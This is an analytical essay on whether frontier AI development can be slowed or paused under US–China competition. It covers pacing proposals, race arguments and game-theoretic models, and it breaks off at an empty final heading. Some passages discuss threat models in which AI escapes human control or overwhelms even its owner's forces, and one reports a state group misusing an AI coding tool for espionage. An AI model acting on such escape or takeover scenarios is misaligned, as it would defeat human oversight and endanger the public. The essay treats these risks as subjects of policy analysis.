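# Whether AI development can be slowed or reversed under strategic competition between states

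## What would slowing or reversing AI development mean, and who could do it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating text, writing software or planning a series of actions. Companies in the United States and China make the most capable general-purpose models. "Frontier AI" means those models and the work of building their successors. Both countries' governments treat it as a source of economic and military power, so they are in strategic competition, a rivalry in which states judge a technology by how it affects their relative power.

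Some of the people who build frontier AI want its development to slow down. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace. Many advocates of a slower pace fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control. The usual reply is that no country can safely slow down while its rival keeps going. The strength of that reply depends on what slowing down would involve, and people use the phrase to mean several quite different things.

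### How companies build and run frontier AI

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A company trains the model by having computers process enormous amounts of text, images and code, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts such material well. Further training, called post-training, gets the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

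A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has drafted a treaty to halt frontier development.) A government can therefore monitor the few sites able to train such a model far more easily than the many sites able to run one.

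Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the most visible driver of AI progress. It requires chips, data centres and electricity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI, Gan (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company has to divide its compute between serving customers, research to make models more capable and research to make them safer. In Gan's scenario, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

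Better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Barnett reports estimates of the yearly saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 of the same chips in two years at the low estimate, and fewer than 30 at the high one. A legal limit on the size of chip clusters would stay useful for years at the low estimate but need rewriting almost at once at the high one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Berkeley institute's draft treaty, is based on the premise that capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms if only compute were limited, and through more compute if only algorithms were limited.

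Data and skilled people matter too, as does the money that pays for all the other inputs. Companies can now generate some of their training data with existing models, so the supply of data is less fixed than it used to be. According to Barnett, still only a few researchers can advance the frontier, which would make it hard for a government to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But models already do part of the research that leads to their successors, and the more of it they do, the less a limit on human researchers would achieve.

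### Four things people call "stopping AI"

A slowdown is a lower rate of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the word "pacing" for controlling when AI above a given capability arrives within a jurisdiction. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways to do this. A government could require companies to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. It could forbid them to use any model less than nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the risk of catastrophe from each company, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that companies shift resources toward safety or toward spreading existing AI only once automated AI research passes a defined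 danger threshold.

A pause holds frontier capability at its current level for a time. The simplest version in the AI Futures Project's list makes companies spend all their compute on customers. Even then the standstill is incomplete, because engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models and companies could stockpile training data for the day the pause ends. Chips would also keep arriving. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts twelve months late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan counts this as a benefit, since the spare compute can go to safety research. Without a rule to that effect the company could use it to catch up instead, and Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists such built-up "overhangs" among the ways restraint can backfire. (Carlsmith works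 at Anthropic, one of the frontier companies, and writes in a personal capacity.)

Slowdowns and pauses also affect risk differently. Gan distinguishes the risk of each increase in capability from the risk of having a model of a given capability in the world at all. A slowdown spreads the same increases over more time, which makes them safer only if someone uses that time for safety work. Meanwhile, existing models stay in service longer. A pause removes the risk of new increases while it lasts, but the risk from models already running continues.

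A limit on use restricts what people may do with AI, not its development. For example, states might ban autonomous weapons or keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic given what armies stand to gain, and prefers narrower "circuit breakers". A state could accept such limits and still develop AI as fast as it can. Enforcing them is also a separate task from enforcing limits on training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference and post-training, and notes that rules on training matter less once a dangerous model exists.

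Reversing AI development means returning to a lower level of capability or use. Reversing use can be as ordinary as a company withdrawing a model from service. Reversing capability is much harder, because a model is a file that can be copied. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take up around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A state that deleted all its copies could not readily prove it had done so.

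### Who could apply a brake

The US government has the most direct means, since it has legal authority over several of the leading companies. The AI Futures Project argues that the government could require them to pace development today with almost no preparation. The group says this would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The size of that effect is uncertain, and it would only occur while American models are ahead. China's government could restrain its own developers. It already regulates what AI services may show the public, though more to maintain social order than to control the pace of research.

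The companies could act by themselves, and Carlsmith describes two ways. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to work on safety until its rivals catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Burning a lead gives a company only as much time as the lead is long. The AI Futures Project, whose estimate Gan uses, puts the United States' lead at four to eight months. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether, because the rival would move more slowly with no one to follow.

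A few other states control parts of the chip supply. Virtually all high-end AI chips come from a small number of factories, which rely on a few suppliers for memory and machinery. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of US policy, identifies Taiwan's TSMC as the leading manufacturer and describes how Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into its chip restrictions against their will. These states could restrict future supply, but they have no control over chips that customers have already installed.

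Investors are the last group that could slow AI development, by refusing to pay for the next data centre or by attaching conditions to their money. But concern about safety has not always made funders hold back. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Anthropic got early money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, prominent figures in a movement that worries about existential risk. The company they helped to start now builds frontier models.

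### How AI became a strategic matter

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national security, which then justifies exceptional measures. The Copenhagen School of Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, which developed the idea, defines it as a successful speech act that persuades a political community to see something as an existential threat to something it values (quoted in Stritzel 2007). A minister who calls something a threat has only attempted securitisation until an audience accepts both the threat and the extraordinary response, according to E-IR's textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. It also allows for a return to normal politics, which Wæver preferred. On this view, AI's strategic status is partly a choice that politicians could reverse, though the technology sets limits. *High vs. Low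 AGI* (2025) predicts that AI will be more firmly established as a security issue the closer it comes to giving a decisive military advantage.

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national AI plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council called AI a strategic technology and "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also admitted that the country lacked high-end chips and top researchers, and called for AI to be safe and controllable. The same year Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), more than a dozen governments, including that of the United States, had announced national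 AI initiatives.

The exceptional measures came on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Thea Rozman Kendler, a bureau official, justified them partly by China's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030, which was the goal of the 2017 plan. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, the idea of controlling compute came from AI safety researchers, who worried about misuse by anyone, and the worry narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

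By July 2025, rivalry over AI had become official US policy. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. President Trump called unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative", in a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommends steering federal AI money away from states with AI rules it considers burdensome. It also recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so security concerns are a reason for scrutiny as well as for faster development.

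Governments also mean different things by AI safety. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words were most closely associated with "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, they were "robustness" and "reliability". The Chinese texts use *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the word most closely associated with it was "stability". Word counts are a crude measure, and the American sample includes a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Still, two governments could sign a text on AI safety and each believe it had promised something different.

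### Is it an arms race?

Several analysts objected early on to describing AI development as an arms race. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that the description was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The Bulletin's editors pointed out that AI is many technologies, most of whose uses are probably not military. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called machine learning a "vast toolbox" and asked what winning would consist of. Scharre similarly argued in a CNAS paper (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He has since noted that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and he sees a contest over which armed forces can adopt it best.

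Parts of this are out of date. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future, and they treated it as a collection of separate tools, such as one for recognising images and another for composing music. A single frontier model now does many of those jobs, which makes it easier to tell who is ahead. The defence budget is also a poor measure, because private companies pay for most frontier development. But AI is still dual-use, with civilian and military applications in the same model, so a state that gives up some progress gives up medicines and productivity along with weapons. Scharre's warning that governments may skimp on testing if they believe they are in a race also still holds, whether or not the belief is correct. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast is good even for the winner.

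A slowdown can have drawbacks and still be feasible. In Gan's scenario, a company that puts safety research first and then resumes development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, while its customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. Those figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and they treat the rival as a fixed deadline of twelve months. A real rival might respond by speeding up, holding steady or slowing down too. The question is therefore whether strategic competition makes a slowdown impossible, because no state would begin one or because others would always cancel its effect, or whether it only causes losses that governments could weigh against the danger.

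## Why might rivalry between states make AI unstoppable?

People usually summarize this argument as "if we slow down, they will get ahead." In full, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI gives a state large military and economic advantages.
2. Being ahead matters, and a lead may last.
3. Rival states will not stop.
4. No state can trust a rival's promise to hold back.
5. Governments can keep AI development going even if investors or voters turn against it.
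6. Therefore no state will slow down.

### Who makes the argument

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) defend nearly all of this argument. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They see "essentially zero" chance that any treaty would limit frontier work in autocracies. They think "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to keep its military edge.

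Officials tend to give a shorter version of this argument. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that the biggest risk with AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that he ranked this above worries about safety or lost jobs (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026). A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In an analysis of the race argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes that recommendation and similar remarks from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Eric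 Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Both men had a commercial interest in light regulation, and China does regulate its AI services.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds the milder view that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), write that Washington fears China would catch up if America slowed, while Beijing fears falling further behind.

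People who believe in an AI race can disagree about how to respond to it. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls to keep chips away from China and its partners. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

### What armed forces want from AI

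Hacking is probably the clearest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, one of them 27 years old. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or break in through it, so attackers and defenders both want the best model. In November 2025 the company had also disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, with about four successful break-ins. Dodge and Hochberg cite both cases to show how much AI can do for a state. The spying campaign also shows that China can benefit from an American model without building an equal one.

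Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wants AI in almost everything it does. His January 2026 strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, names seven leading projects (Department of War, 2026). One would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another would have AI agents help with every stage of a battle, from planning the campaign to striking the target. A third would give the latest commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of getting AI to do what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. A critic objects in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the strategy rewards fast adoption whether or not the AI is reliable. That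 is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but he clearly puts speed first.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command and would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

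AI could also help states make and move equipment. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute writes that China is working towards fully automated shipyards, and cites a report that an AI program laid out a warship's electrical system in about a day, a job that normally takes a human team about a year. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, think this kind of economic strength matters more than any single weapon. Germany and Japan had some of the better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies could replace their losses and absorb their mistakes. American car factories helped make tanks and aircraft.

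All this is good evidence that AI is useful in war, but weaker evidence that a state needs the world's most capable model. A cheap drone can run on fairly simple software, and the new command's main problems are with buying, building and organising. A government could slow frontier training and still field large numbers of drones. A military would find a slowdown hardest to accept in cyber operations, where the newest model seems to make a direct difference.

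### Does a lead turn into dominance?

The most dramatic version of the race argument relies on a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Mateusz separates four claims that people often run together:

- AI could give a superpower such an advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have it.
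- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to get it is still the best policy once rivals react.

Mateusz finds that most of the debate is about how rivals would react, while people take the other three claims for granted.

The usual argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then do the research even faster. If that worked, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. But Mateusz points out that nobody knows what conditions the process needs or where it would stop. Mateusz also argues that superior power often fails to deliver control, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. I would not rely too heavily on those wars, because they show how hard it is to install a friendly government, which is a different task from disarming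 a rival.

Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would hurt China or the United States, but it would not end their independence.

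A lead in AI models usually has to become a lead in something an army can use before it brings a military advantage. If an army takes a year to adopt a model, a six-month lead may be of little use to it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a state leads in, by how much and for how long. Drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as software. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* noted that American strategy treats technological leadership as if it automatically produced military advantage. According to Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has said that the department has under-deployed AI. Hegseth's remedy is to require suppliers to make new models available to the military within 30 days of public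 release.

A lead in compute may last longer. *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (IANS, 2026) reports Bessent's forecast that the United States will have 80 percent of the world's computing power by 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that proposed safety rules would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. On those numbers, the United States could adopt such rules and stay well ahead, but this conclusion does not extend to a long pause by one country alone.

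Prasad and Welch argue that even a short lag in AI can do harm because the race is indefinite. Unlike a definite race, which has a finish line, an indefinite one lets either side regain the lead, but being behind at any moment is dangerous. They compare AI to the British and German competition to build battleships before 1914. If China briefly drew level, they argue, President Xi might attack Taiwan before the chance passed. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term from an interview with the historian Nick Mulder, who saw it in Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941.

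But a growing American lead could have the same effect. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI projects, if it believed US companies were close to AGI. Karl Mueller, whose work appears in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, adds that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A false belief that a rival is about to win could still start a war. The danger of closing windows is therefore a reason to avoid sudden shifts in either direction, and it gives little support to racing.

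### Would China keep going regardless?

The answer depends partly on why China is developing AI. One possibility is a security dilemma, a pattern the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Sarah Kreps, applying Jervis to AI, argues that the main problem is ambiguity. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence will assume the worst. AI makes this harder to judge because much of the progress is in private code, data and computer clusters, which outsiders cannot count as they once counted missiles. A model that finds security flaws also looks the same whether its owner means to repair or exploit them.

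In a security dilemma, each side speeds up partly because the other does, so if one slowed down, the other might too. Dodge and Hochberg reject this reading of China. They think its leaders want a different world order and would pursue it whatever Washington did. They also think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

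According to Mateusz, the Chinese Communist Party had not said by early 2025 whether it was seeking AI that would give it a decisive advantage. AI was one of its many priorities, and it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noticed that the commission proposing a new Manhattan Project offered no evidence that China was attempting the same. Even Dodge and Hochberg describe China as a "fast-follower". They write that Chinese developers use American models to train their own, which they then release openly to hurt American companies' business.

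This evidence suggests but does not prove that China mainly wants to use AI widely. The public statements are incomplete, and some are nearly two years old. Wide use also requires good models, which Chinese companies are building. An American crash programme could change Beijing's aims, and Mateusz warns that the commission's proposal might start the race it was meant to answer.

Since then the two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in November that a new dialogue on "superintelligence" would also cover how to test advanced models before release. But Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and the dialogue includes no commitment to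 slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Bessent said China was willing to hold these talks about AI because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China has more reason to accept limits than the United States does, which is a problem for the argument that China will never stop racing. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that China's interest is insincere. They may be right, but then the objection to a slowdown is that nobody could trust China's promise, rather than that China would refuse to make one.

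### Trust and state power

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons to distrust a treaty. They argue that American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies ignored it. They also argue that inspectors would have little to look at, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They cite Germany's evasion of the limits on its armed forces after the First World War as a precedent.

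Dodge and Hochberg's example of German cheating is weaker than it looks. By their own account, the other powers knew about the cheating and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. Instead of a treaty, they propose holding China back by controlling chips and chipmaking equipment, which could work for five to ten years by estimates they cite. But if governments can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they might be able to track them for a treaty too. Dodge and Hochberg admit that smugglers and cloud services already defeat some of the controls, which would be a problem for either policy.

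Governments have considerable power to keep AI development going. Guancha, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that polls show strong American opposition to data centres, while the US government treats building them as an urgent matter of national security. Hegseth has created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any Pentagon requirement not fixed by law. The new military command needs approval from Congress, but according to Vincent, the officials planning it wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. This power is limited because Hegseth's strategy relies on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment, which the state would have to replace if investors withdrew.

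A government that can build AI over its citizens' objections can usually also force its companies to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg write that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew the versions of Mythos and Fable that were then publicly available. Rivalry with China did not prevent this.

### Do useful technologies always get built?

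Some people expect AI development to continue because they accept technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. The everyday version is that if something is possible and useful, someone will build it. The more careful version holds that states that reject a powerful technology lose power to competitors that adopt it. Over time the adopters set the terms for the rest, even if everyone would have preferred a world without the technology.

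The main reply is that people decide at every stage what to fund, what to forbid and what counts as useful. People can also easily overestimate how often useful things get built, because technologies abandoned early are much less visible than the ones around us. Even if somebody was always going to build advanced AI, it could still arrive, say, five years later, and that delay may be what matters to anyone who needs time to make AI safe.

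Few of the strategists are determinists about policy. Dodge and Hochberg borrow the strategist Colin Gray's idea that technology races are about politics, and they believe American action can slow China down. The editors of the collection that includes Kreps and Fearon say its papers do not accept determinism either. The competitive version is stronger, but it applies only while rivals remain free to adopt what others give up, so it needs the same claims about rivals and trust as the original argument.

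### Could going faster be safer?

Kreps makes the unusual argument that reaching AGI quickly would leave less time for states to blunder into war. She argues that they are most likely to do so while they are unsure what their rivals can do. She compares the time before AGI, when partial systems exist and nobody knows how close anyone is to building it, to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

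She also expects AGI to help. It could simulate how sanctions or a blockade would play out and show leaders how an adversary might interpret their actions. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move, even if they wanted different things.

For Kreps's argument to hold, governments would need to see one another's test results, scale of training and other signs of progress, though not one another's code. Kreps admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. States are more tempted to hide their progress when the race is close.

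Miles Brundage, in the chapter after Kreps's, thinks speed itself is the danger. He notes that companies that once held models back for many months now often describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway and hurrying would save little time. Most of the benefit in Kreps's account seems to come from openness, which would also make it easier for rivals to slow down together.

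### Which premises carry the conclusion

Governments want AI for its military and economic benefits, but this does not show that a slowdown is impossible. Two states can each want an advantage and still prefer that neither has it. The bigger the advantage, the more each side would gain from being sure that the other could not get it. State power does not settle the question either, since governments can use it to speed up AI development or to slow it down.

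The remaining claims are that rivals will not stop and that nobody can trust them if they promise to. If China would slow down when the United States did, and each could check on the other, the conclusion would fail even if all the other claims were true. The conclusion would be much stronger if China would continue whatever happened, but it would still not fully hold, because a country that is ahead could slow down and let its rivals catch up. Amodei accepts this, though it would give the United States only months.

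The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the winner will be able to control what it builds. Bauschard criticises Amodei for warning that AI could escape human control and then, when discussing China, treating AI as an obedient tool of the state. Prasad and Welch allow for the problem, but they would keep racing unless the safety concerns became "overwhelming". Hegseth and Bessent have in effect judged that the concerns are not overwhelming. Leaders who judged otherwise would have much less reason to want to win, and might fear a rival's success almost as much as their own. Whether they could then hold back would depend on how each side ranked the possible outcomes: both racing, both holding back, or one racing alone.

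## Is racing the rational choice for each side?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to compare those outcomes. Suppose two states must each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for more capable frontier AI or hold back. Each outcome has a payoff, an illustrative number for how much a government values it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, they spend a great deal, end up roughly level and get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

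Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. People usually have this dilemma in mind when they say that nobody can risk slowing down.

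### What a risk of disaster changes

These payoffs leave out the chance that the AI itself does serious harm. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, has a probability q of ending in a disaster that leaves each state with a payoff of −6. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. If q is above 0.1, a state does better to restrain itself when its rival does.

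But racing is still better against a rival that races. The payoff from racing is 1 − 7q, and the payoff from restraint is −6q, which is lower for any q below 1. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back faces the same risk and also loses the race.

| Outcome for a state | No risk | 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
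| It restrains itself alone | 0 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.4 |

With a 20 percent risk, this is an assurance game with two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Both states restrain themselves in one and race in the other. Each prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

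If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, and a race has a 20 percent risk of ending in catastrophe, restraint is worth 3p − 1.2(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − 0.4(1 − p). Restraint is then better when p is above about 44 percent. For any risk q, p must exceed (1 − q)/(9q), which is 63 percent when q is 15 percent and 26 percent when q is 30 percent. It could therefore be rational for a government to race even if it believes that a race has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe and that its rival has a one in three chance of holding back.

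*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk in its own model. It cites surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave an outcome this bad at least a 10 percent chance. These figures make an assurance game plausible, but the 10 percent threshold in the example depends entirely on the payoffs.

### How much depends on the numbers?

If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 4, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached about 36 percent. The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster is. With the prize at 4, a government that thought losing control of AI was no worse than losing the race (0 instead of −6) would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if the risk exceeded 25 percent. If it put the disaster at −96, the threshold would be 1 percent.

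*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a general formula for which game the two countries are playing. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates, and c the harm to both countries from the danger that acceleration brings. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, and first place is worth 10 more than second, the expected gain from hurrying is 3. A shared harm above 3 would outweigh that gain. Making second place less painful would also reduce the incentive to hurry, because it reduces A − B even if nobody becomes more afraid of AI.

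Abraham and colleagues assume that one hurried project is as dangerous as two. If two were much more dangerous, states might have no reason to race. If the risk were 20 percent with one racer and 40 percent with two, mutual racing in the example would be worth −1.8, compared with −1.2 for restraint alone, so a state should hold back even if its rival doesn't. But a lone racer might also be much safer, because it could take its time with no rival close behind. If the risk were 8 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, racing alone would be worth 3.2 and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

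States also make these choices more than once. Suppose the original game, with no risk of disaster, is repeated, and each side threatens to race forever if the other breaks its word. A side that breaks its word gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in every later round. Mutual restraint can then last if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. But AGI might end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns from ordinary AI progress then matter more. So restraint would probably be easier to agree on before a breakthrough looks close.

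States may also have options besides restraint and racing, such as sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds that dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

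### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They are responding to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. These proposals are based on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and describe three dangers that follow.

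One danger of racing is war. A state that expected its rival to gain total superiority would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before that happened. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike to try to avoid nuclear retaliation. The United States could escape this danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide its progress, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Chinese spying would not solve the problem either, because China would keep up if the spying succeeded and have more reason to attack if it failed.

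Another danger is loss of control. An AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that owns it. To give that state a decisive advantage, the AI would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to respond, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is concentration of power. The company, project leader or officials who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect. This danger may deter governments less than the other dangers do, because the people deciding whether to race may expect to control the AI themselves.

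Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case.) With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the other side is more than about 11 percent likely to show restraint too. They therefore think that checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect" and still work.

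But the 11 percent comes from assuming that even a successful lone racer gets only 2 out of 10, so that winning is nearly as bad as losing. People who favour a race would dispute that assumption. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would go ahead. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States stops. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it should continue unless it can get the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent.

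The argument is aimed at people who believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, each side has less to gain from winning, and China would have less reason to start a war to avoid losing. Losing control of AI could still be dangerous, since AI might do enormous harm even if it couldn't disarm a nuclear power.

### Trading safety for speed

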